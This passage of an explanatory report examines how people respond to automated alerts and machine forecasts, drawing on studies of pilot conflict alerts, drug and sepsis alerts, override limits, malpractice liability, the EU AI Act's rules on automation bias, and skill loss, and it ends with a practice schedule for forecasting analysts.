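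With a simple on-off alert, the automation classified 60 of every 80 aircraft correctly in both experiments. In the first, it missed 10 conflicts and gave 10 false alarms. In the second, the researchers lowered the threshold, so it missed 4 conflicts and gave 16 false alarms.

Pilots did better with the lower threshold. Their error in the joystick task was about 11% smaller, as one would expect if they spent less time looking for conflicts that the alert had missed. They were also much better at telling conflicts from harmless aircraft. Their d′, a standard measure of this ability on which 0 means guessing, was 3.38, compared with 1.89 in the first experiment. Someone who leans towards neither answer would be right about 95% of the time with a d′ of 3.38 and about 83% of the time with a d′ of 1.89.

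Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain such a large improvement. Each experiment had its own group of only 12 pilots, so some of the improvement may be due to differences between the groups.

The evidence that false alarms made pilots slower to act is mixed. The second experiment had more false alarms, and pilots responded more slowly in it both when the joystick task was easy and when the alert had three levels instead of just on and off. With the on-off alert, however, they complied more than in the first experiment, which was reasonable because about 70% of the alerts were still true. Wickens and Colcombe warn against expecting the same where events are rare and most alerts are false.

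The number of alerts may also affect whether sound is a good idea. In the first experiment, pilots detected conflicts more accurately with the voice than with the coloured border, and their joystick control was no worse. In the second, which had more alerts, their control seemed slightly worse with the voice, though that difference could be due to chance.

### How reliable an alert has to be

According to earlier research that Wickens and Colcombe cite, an aid stops helping when its reliability falls below about 75%. Below that, people may keep using the aid even though they would do better to ignore it.

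The 75% figure is easy to misapply to rare events. The machine that monitors the ports is right in 95% of its checks, yet 85% of its warnings are false. A machine that never gave a warning would be right in 99% of checks. An accuracy of 75% corresponds to a d′ of about 1.35, which is a better yardstick because it doesn't depend on the base rate. The port machine's d′ is about 2.9, so it distinguishes dangerous weeks from safe ones very well. Analysts may still stop opening its warnings if most are false, and hospitals have the most evidence on this.

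### Drug alerts

When a doctor prescribes a drug electronically, the software may warn that the patient is allergic to it or that it interacts with another drug. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of such alerts. Doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of them. Reviewers, mostly pharmacists and physicians, judged between 29% and 100% of the overrides to be appropriate.

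How often doctors were right to override an alert varied with the type of alert. Across studies, between 63% and 100% of allergy alert overrides were appropriate, often because the patient had taken the drug before without harm. For drug interaction alerts, the range was 0% to 95%. The criteria for an appropriate override differed between studies, so some of this variation may come from the reviewers rather than the doctors. In all five studies that measured harm, it was more common after inappropriate overrides.

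Doctors can have a high share of appropriate overrides without reading the alerts. If 80 of 100 alerts are unnecessary, a doctor who dismisses all 100 without looking will be right 80% of the time. An intensive-care study in the review offers better evidence of judgement. Doctors in that study overrode 97% of alerts about kidney function but only 2% of those about drugs unsuitable for older patients, so they evidently had not stopped paying attention to alerts in general. Reviewers considered 87.5% of the kidney overrides appropriate.

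Very few potential drug interactions harm the patient. In *The impact of drug-drug interaction alerts on drug-drug interactions and patient harms*, Baysari, Li and colleagues examined over 2,000 patient charts from before and after five Australian hospitals introduced electronic records. They found 37,229 potential interactions, of which 200 caused harm. Software that flagged every potential interaction would give about 185 unnecessary alerts for each harmful interaction. Two of the hospitals introduced alerts with their new records and three did not. The alerts made no significant difference to harm.

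*Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) pooled eight studies with 43,413 patients. The alerts changed what doctors prescribed but did not significantly reduce harmful interactions. The true effect could be anything from a 44% reduction in the odds of harm to a 34% increase.

### A sepsis model outside the company that made it

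In sepsis, the body's reaction to an infection damages its organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which supplies electronic records to many American hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan and found it much less accurate than Epic had reported. The model triggered alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. The paper's counts imply that about 12% of the patients with alerts had sepsis. Doctors had already given many of these sepsis patients timely antibiotics. The model identified only 183 who had not received them, or about one for every 38 patients it flagged.

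Epic released a new version in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits in four American health systems. For each system they found the threshold that would detect 60% of sepsis cases:

| Health system | Visits with sepsis | Threshold score (0–100) | Flagged patients who developed sepsis |
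|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 26% |
| Emory, Atlanta | 3.5% | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 1.8% | 35 | 20% |

At the same detection rate, the old version would have been right about only 7% to 14% of the patients it flagged. The new version is clearly better, but most of its alerts are still false. Thresholds also differ so much between hospitals that no hospital should copy another's. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would detect fewer than 60% of its cases.

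The 60% also makes the alert look somewhat better than it is. Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available, because the model cannot score them reliably. In Michigan these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases, so the alert would have caught only about 42% of the total.

The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so the number of false alarms depends on how they are counted. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, studied the new version at three hospitals near Boston, where it ran without showing its scores to staff. Counted by patient, it gave 6 false alerts for each true one. When the researchers checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed its predictions within eight hours, which is closer to what a nurse experiences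 during a shift, it gave 24 false alerts for each true one.

Hospitals often mute further alerts for several hours after the first. In the Boston data, muting for eight hours left the model barely better than chance at predicting when sepsis would begin, probably because early false alarms muted later, useful ones.

Even so, sepsis alerts seem to do more good than drug alerts. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a randomised trial of 598 emergency patients in which an alert that also notified a pharmacist cut the median wait for antibiotics from 3.0 hours to 2.3. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found that the risk of death was 19% lower with alerts, though hospitals that introduce alerts may also be improving their care in other ways. *Digital innovation in healthcare* allowed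 for existing trends and found that deaths fell significantly in two of three English hospital groups that introduced sepsis screening tools. A warning that is wrong four times in five can be worthwhile if checking it is quick and the event is deadly.

### Graded alarms

With a single threshold, a score just above it triggers the same warning as the highest possible score. A graded alarm has two or more thresholds and shows how likely the event is. The shipping company could use its high threshold for a red warning and its middle threshold for an amber one. Over the 100 weeks, it would get 172 red warnings, of which 42% would be true, and 413 amber ones, of which 4% would be true. The analyst could check the red ones at once and the amber ones when there is time.

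Experiments give mixed support for adding a middle level of alert. In Wickens and Colcombe's study, some of the pilots' alerts had a middle level for aircraft that would pass at about the critical distance. It did not improve the pilots' detection of conflicts in either experiment, and in the first it made their joystick control about 7% worse. About half of the middle-level alerts were true, so a pilot who got one still had to study the display and had only seconds to do it. Two earlier studies that the paper cites did find some benefit.

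In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, people received an aid's yes-or-no answer and an estimate of its certainty. The aid was about as good as the port machine, with a d′ of 3, but people used it much less effectively than pairs of people used each other's judgements. An estimate of certainty, like the confidence figures on a forecaster's screen, helps only if people know how to use it.

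One solution is to attach a different action to each grade. *Impact of a Sepsis Quality Improvement Initiative on Clinical and Operational Outcomes* describes a Louisiana hospital that uses a test to sort patients into "sepsis unlikely", "possible" and "probable", each with its own treatment pathway. The hospital made several other changes in the same programme, so its overall results do not isolate the effect of the grades. Forecasters usually have hours rather than seconds, so grades with set actions are worth trying, but a team should compare them with a single threshold before keeping them.

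### What a forecasting team should log

To choose a threshold, a team needs its own records. For each check, it should log:

- the machine's score, even when there was no warning, with the date and the version of the model
- when the analyst opened the warning, what they did about it and how long it took
- whether the analyst already knew of the danger
- whether the event happened, and when

The team can use the scores below the threshold to work out how many hits and false alarms any other threshold would have produced. The third item would show whether the machine has the weakness of Epic's first model, which often flagged patients whom doctors were already treating.

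Ray and Wilson (2026) found that researchers have defined "alert fatigue" poorly. A team will therefore learn more from measuring what share of warnings analysts open, and how quickly they open them, than from asking analysts whether they feel fatigued. If analysts open a smaller share in weeks with many warnings than in weeks with few, the threshold is probably too low for the staff available.

Misses are easy to count when the event is public, like a strike. When the event is hidden, like fraud, the team also has to investigate a random sample of the cases without a warning.

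Warnings can also distort the record of the machine's accuracy. If the company warns a port's managers and they settle with the union, the log will show a false alarm, even though the warning was right. Wong and colleagues point out that in hospitals an alert may instead make the model look more accurate, by prompting doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics that researchers then use to identify sepsis. The least distorted data come from a trial period in which the machine records its scores but shows no warnings, as in the Boston hospitals.

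Estimating the machine's detection rate takes a long time when events are rare. After 2,000 checks, the company would have seen about 20 strikes. If the machine had detected 18 of them, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 70% to 97%. The team can start with the threshold that produces as many warnings as its analysts can properly check, and adjust it as the record grows.

It also has to watch for sudden changes. According to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, within a month of its first COVID-19 patient, after nurses reported that there were too many. A wave of strikes across an industry could likewise give the shipping company's analyst too many warnings, even if every one were true.

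## Setting the rules for overrides, responsibility and practice

The shipping company's analyst lowered the machine's forecast from 60% to 40%. The company has to decide whether analysts may make such changes, how large they can be, and what analysts must record when they make them.

### How far experts may change the forecast

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether people accept an imperfect algorithm more readily if they can adjust its forecasts. In their first experiment, 288 people predicted the percentile ranks of 20 real high-school students on a maths test, using nine facts about each student. They were paid for accuracy and could use their own predictions or those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

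Only 32% of participants chose the model when they had to accept its predictions unchanged. When they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it, and when they could replace 10 of the 20 predictions, 73% did. Both groups that could change predictions were more accurate than the group that couldn't, because more of their members used the model.

A second experiment, with 816 people online, tested how small the permitted adjustment could be. Again, fewer than half (47%) chose a model they couldn't change. The share rose to 71% when people could adjust the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles or up to 5, and to 68% when the limit was 2. An adjustment of two percentiles can do little harm to a forecast, so allowing one is a low-risk way to get more people to use a model.

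In a third experiment, 818 people made ten predictions using an assigned method, saw their results, and chose a method for ten more. In the second round, people who could adjust the model by up to 10 percentiles had an average error of 17.9, about the same as those who used the model unchanged (18.2). The average error was 20.3 for those who could adjust it freely and 24.5 for those who used only their own predictions. People chose these methods themselves, so the differences may partly reflect who chose each method. But the researchers randomly decided whether to offer each person limited or free adjustment, and those offered limited adjustment were more accurate overall. In the first round, people had been equally satisfied with limited and free adjustment.

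In the first round, people who had to use the model unchanged forecast better than those who could adjust it freely, and about as well as those who could adjust it within a limit. These results therefore do not show that the adjustments improved the forecasts. The benefit came from getting people to use the model at all. An organisation that can publish the machine's forecast unchanged would gain no accuracy from allowing small changes, though its staff might resent the machine less.

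The participants also had no information that the model lacked, and they were not professional forecasters. A limit can do more harm when an expert knows something important that the machine doesn't. If the true chance of an event is p, a forecast of q has this expected Brier score:

Expected score = p × (1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first part is the same whatever the forecast, so the avoidable error is the part that grows with the square of the distance between the forecast and the true probability. If the machine's 60% is right, an analyst who moves it by 10 points adds 0.01 to the expected score, and one who moves it by 30 points adds 0.09. A 10-point limit on changes prevents the larger error. But suppose the union signed a two-year agreement this morning, the machine's forecast doesn't account for it, and the true chance of a strike is 5%. Leaving the forecast at 60% adds 0.30. The limit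 lets the analyst lower it only to 50%, which still adds 0.20.

The right limit is also hard to choose. A tight limit on the demand planners whom Fildes and colleagues studied would have blocked many useful changes along with the few very bad ones.

### What each override rule leaves to score

The choice of rule also determines what the company can learn later:

| Rule | What the analyst may do | What the company can score later |
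|---|---|---|
| No override | Nothing | The machine only, unless the analyst records a separate forecast |
| Bounded override | Change the forecast within a limit | Whether small changes help, but not whether larger ones would have |
| Free override | Change the forecast by any amount | The full effect of every change |
| Override with a written reason | Change it by any amount after explaining why | The full effect, and which kinds of reason lead to better forecasts |

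If the company limits the size of overrides, it can recover the missing information by asking the analyst to record the figure they would have chosen without the limit. If it allows no overrides, it can ask the analyst for a private forecast before they see the machine's.

Dietvorst and colleagues did not test written reasons, so the main argument for them is the information they add to the record. Suppose an office makes 200 overrides in a year, with no net effect on its average score. If the 80 whose written reasons cite new facts improved the score by 0.03 on average, the other 120 must have worsened it by 0.02 on average. The office could then keep the first kind and stop the second.

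This works only if the reasons are easy to sort. The demand planners' free-form notes were little help to them later. A short list of choices (such as "new fact", "error in the machine's facts" and "disagree with its weighting") plus one sentence of detail would be easier to use. Analysts should also give a reason when they leave the machine's forecast unchanged. If only overrides require writing, a busy analyst can save time by agreeing.

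The company could start with a 10-point limit on overrides and let analysts exceed it if they name a fact that the machine missed and a colleague confirms it. The analyst could then respond fully to the union's agreement, but could move the forecast by at most 10 points on a general feeling that it is too high. After a few hundred overrides, the company could use the scores to decide whether to raise, lower or remove the limit.

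### What experts have to answer for

People check a machine's advice more carefully when they are accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer automation-bias errors under either kind of accountability. In a thesis on the subject, Wilkins cites the experiment as evidence that accountability can improve performance, but notes that little research has examined accountability among people who work with machines.

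Professional pilots did not perform significantly better when Mosier and colleagues made them accountable. Pilots already answer for the safety of every flight, so further accountability may add little. It is more likely to have an effect where nobody has checked accuracy before, as in many forecasting offices.

A forecasting office can hold analysts accountable for their average score over many questions, compared with the machine's score on the same questions. It shouldn't investigate only the overrides that turn out badly, because analysts would soon learn that they are blamed less for a mistake they share with the machine than for one they make by overriding it.

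### Malpractice suits against doctors who disagree with AI

Doctors may already face this problem in American courts. In *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, Bettelheim (2026) reported in November on research suggesting that doctors who reject an AI's finding are more likely to lose a malpractice suit. Bernstein and colleagues published the study in *NEJM AI* in June 2025. More than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in invented cases, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025).

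In one case, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. The share of jurors who sided with the patient depended on what they read about the AI:

| What jurors read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 56% |
| The AI had also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI had also missed it, and how often its negative results are wrong | about 33% |
| The AI had found the bleed | 73% |

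In a second case, about a missed lung cancer, 79% sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer.

The law gives radiologists a reason to act on AI flags they believe are false. Suppose an AI flags 100 scans on which a radiologist sees no bleeding, and the radiologist is right about 98 of them. A radiologist who rejects all 100 flags will miss two bleeds, and each could lead to a lawsuit that is harder to defend than without the AI. One who orders another scan for every patient will avoid both lawsuits. The 98 unnecessary scans take up patients' time, worry them and cost them money, but have very little effect on the radiologist.

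The jurors' reaction is partly reasonable. If the AI found the bleed, it was probably visible on the scan, which is some evidence that a careful radiologist would have found it too. But a jury sees only the rejected flag that turned out to be right, not the 98 that the same radiologist correctly rejected. Bettelheim reports that fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist when they knew the AI's error rate. So a hospital that logs how often its AI's flags are false could give its doctors better information and a better legal defence.

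The order of work also affects how jurors assign blame. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes an experiment by the same team with 282 mock jurors, published in March 2026. In the case they judged, the AI flagged a bleed but the radiologist wrongly found none. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, nearly 75% of jurors thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care. This fell to 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. The experiment can't show whether reading first or reading twice made the difference. Still, it gives hospitals a legal reason to have doctors record their own judgement first, even if this doesn't make them more accurate.

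### When jurors and experts forgive disagreement

People do not always think badly of a doctor who rejects an AI's advice. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians to judge a doctor treating ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose of chemotherapy or an unusual one, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The patient came to harm in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other careful doctors could have made the same decision.

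The American adults gave these average ratings:

| Dose the doctor gave | The AI had recommended it | The AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Unusual | 5.16 | 4.74 |

Participants rated a doctor's decision 0.42 points more reasonable when it followed the AI's advice, whichever dose the doctor gave, and another 0.29 points more reasonable when the dose was standard. A doctor who rejected a standard recommendation was therefore rated lower for both reasons. A doctor who rejected an unusual recommendation went against the AI but followed normal practice, and participants judged this about as reasonable as accepting the advice. The American results matched those of a 2020 experiment by Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, reported in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*.

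German judges rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, so physicians' ratings matter more there than the public's. The German physicians also judged rejecting the standard recommendation more harshly than accepting it (5.31 versus 6.03). Their ratings were higher overall than the public's, which suggests that experts may be more lenient towards other doctors.

All of this evidence comes from people who read short invented cases. Real jurors hear witnesses and deliberate together, and most malpractice suits end in a settlement. But doctors and hospitals have to guess how a court would react, with few real rulings to guide them.

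In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to protect clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. A law that protected doctors who followed wrong advice, but not those who rejected right advice, would make agreeing with the AI even safer legally. Under a better law, liability in both cases would depend on whether the doctor had examined the evidence with reasonable care.

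### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include some of those used in education, employment and criminal proceedings. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who oversee such a system must be able "to remain aware" of a possible tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias. They must also be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it.

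These rules do not apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives starting dates of 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists directly and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The EU postponed the rules partly because the technical standards for compliance were not ready. The law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the Act's general starting date.

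Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that Article 14 requires the provider that develops a system to make awareness of automation bias possible, but does not require the provider to reduce the bias. A hospital or court that uses the system must assign competent people to oversee it, but has no specific duty concerning automation bias, even though it controls many of the causes, such as how much time staff have for each case.

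A provider might try to meet the requirement with a warning in the manual or on the screen, but the evidence for such warnings is poor. Skitka's "Verify" prompt, for example, had no significant effect. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards refer to the current state of research, which would at least make it harder for providers to rely on a measure that has failed in experiments.

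They also warn that automation bias will be hard to prove, because the right decision is often unknown. An organisation would have much better evidence if it recorded experts' own judgements before showing them the machine's output, since it could then count how often they switched from a right judgement to a wrong one.

Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum. An inspector can check compliance with this procedure more easily than a person's awareness of automation bias.

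### Which skills fade

Experts can override a machine sensibly only if they can still do the task themselves. Stephen Casner, a psychologist at NASA, led a study of this problem with 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots’ Performance* (2014) reports that the researchers switched off more and more of the automation, introduced faults in the instruments, and asked the pilots every two minutes what they were thinking about.

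The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft reasonably well by hand. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without the computer's help. When an instrument failed, they usually noticed something was wrong but were poor at working out the cause. Casner compared the hand skills to riding a bicycle, which people can still do years after learning it well.

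The study compared different skills at a single point in time, so it cannot show how much skill each pilot had lost. Some pilots may never have been good at the skills that tested weakest. Casner said that pilots do not really learn how to plan an investigation of a fault. More practice would help in either case, but pilots who never learned a method would need to be taught one first.

The result is discouraging for forecasters because nearly all of their work is mental. An analyst who stops using the machine for a day will still know how to open the databases and fill in the form. The harder parts are choosing a base rate, noticing missing information and deciding how much a new fact should change the estimate.

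The best-known recent evidence of skill loss comes from a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to mark suspicious growths. They looked only at examinations done without the AI. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients before the centres introduced the AI and in 22.4% of 648 in the months afterwards. The rate fell by 6 percentage points, or about a fifth, not by about 6% as Bengio and colleagues summarised it.

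Chance alone is unlikely to explain the result, but the study design does not rule out other explanations. The researchers did not randomly assign patients to the two periods or, within the second, to examination with or without AI. If doctors tended to use the AI for patients more likely to have adenomas, the patients examined without it would have had fewer to find. The centres also did many more colonoscopies in the second period, so doctors may have been more tired or rushed.

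A few months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have got used to waiting for the AI's marks and searched less actively when there were none. Researchers could test this by measuring how quickly detection recovers after the AI is switched off. If it recovers within days, a hospital mainly needs to keep its doctors attentive to the screen, but if it takes months, the doctors need regular practice without the AI.

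### Training with a machine that fails

Practice without the machine preserves the expert's skill, but doesn't teach them to notice the machine's mistakes. In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested a way to teach this. Their 24 participants ran a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended what to do. During training, some experienced rare failures of the aid. The researchers then recorded how much of the relevant information each person checked before accepting a diagnosis.

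Participants who had experienced failures checked significantly more, though many still did not check everything they should have. Those who followed a wrong diagnosis had tended to check little. Experiencing failures therefore seems to change behaviour where warnings often do not. However, the experiment had only 24 participants, so it is weak evidence of how many wrong decisions such training would prevent. It also did not test whether the effect would last for months in a real job.

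The type of failure probably matters too. Someone who has seen an aid give wrong diagnoses has a reason to check its diagnoses, but not necessarily to look for faults when it reports nothing. Training should therefore include cases in which the machine leaves something out, since omission errors were the kind that Skitka's training failed to reduce.

### A practice schedule for forecasters

Suppose that the shipping company's analyst forecasts ten questions a week, or about 500 a year. The company could use this schedule:

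| When | What the analyst does | What the company records |
|---|---|---|
| One question in ten, chosen at random | Forecasts without ever seeing the machine's number | The analyst's score and the machine's |
| One session a month | Reviews ten old machine forecasts, some with seeded errors | Errors found, and sound forecasts wrongly rejected |
| Every Friday | Reviews the questions settled that week | Scores for the first estimate, the machine and the final forecast |
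| Every three months | Reviews overrides by type of reason | Which types improved the forecasts |

**Unaided questions.** The analyst already records a first estimate for every question, but may not research it fully when the machine's answer will follow. On unaided questions, the analyst knows that no machine answer will follow. If they do clearly better on these than on ordinary first estimates, expecting help is probably making them put less effort into the ordinary ones. The company can still run the machine in the background and use its forecast for the actual decision, so the practice need not put any ships at risk.

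If one question in ten is unaided, the analyst would answer 50 a year without the machine. The company should compare the analyst's score with the machine's on those questions, because questions are harder in some years than in others. Even so, 50 are too few to detect a modest loss of skill. If the difference between their squared errors typically varies by 0.2 from question to question, the average difference has a margin of error of about 0.055. Pooling 300 questions from six analysts would reduce this to about 0.023, so the company would learn sooner whether its analysts as a group are losing skill than whether any one of them is.

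The company should seed errors only in old forecasts that nobody will act on, and choose questions whose outcomes the analyst doesn't know. Each error should be a false statement that the analyst can check, such as a union vote that never happened, with the probability raised to match. Changing only the probability, say from 60% to 80%, wouldn't work because the analyst couldn't prove that 80% is wrong. In other forecasts, the company can delete an important fact, such as a new pay offer, to see whether the analyst finds it unprompted.

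Analysts should know that the sessions contain errors, but not how many. If the number varies from none to four and averages two, each analyst will review about 24 faulty forecasts and 96 sound ones in a year. The sound ones are needed because an analyst could otherwise score perfectly by rejecting everything. An analyst who finds 18 of the 24 errors has a detection rate of 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 55% to 88%. That is precise enough to identify someone who rarely checks, but not to rank colleagues. The company should explain each missed error the same day, while the analyst still remembers why the forecast looked right.

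Many of the company's questions take months to settle, so the analyst also needs some that can be scored within a week or two. For a strike that might happen by April, the company could add "Will the union announce a vote by Friday?" and "Will the two sides meet next week?", which give the analyst quick practice with the same evidence. The Friday review should cover accepted forecasts as well as overrides, and use running averages so that one lucky week doesn't count for much.

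The schedule takes time, and the company can adjust it as results arrive. If unaided scores fall, the company can raise the share of unaided questions from one in ten to one in five. If analysts find most false facts but few omissions, the monthly session can include more forecasts with something missing.
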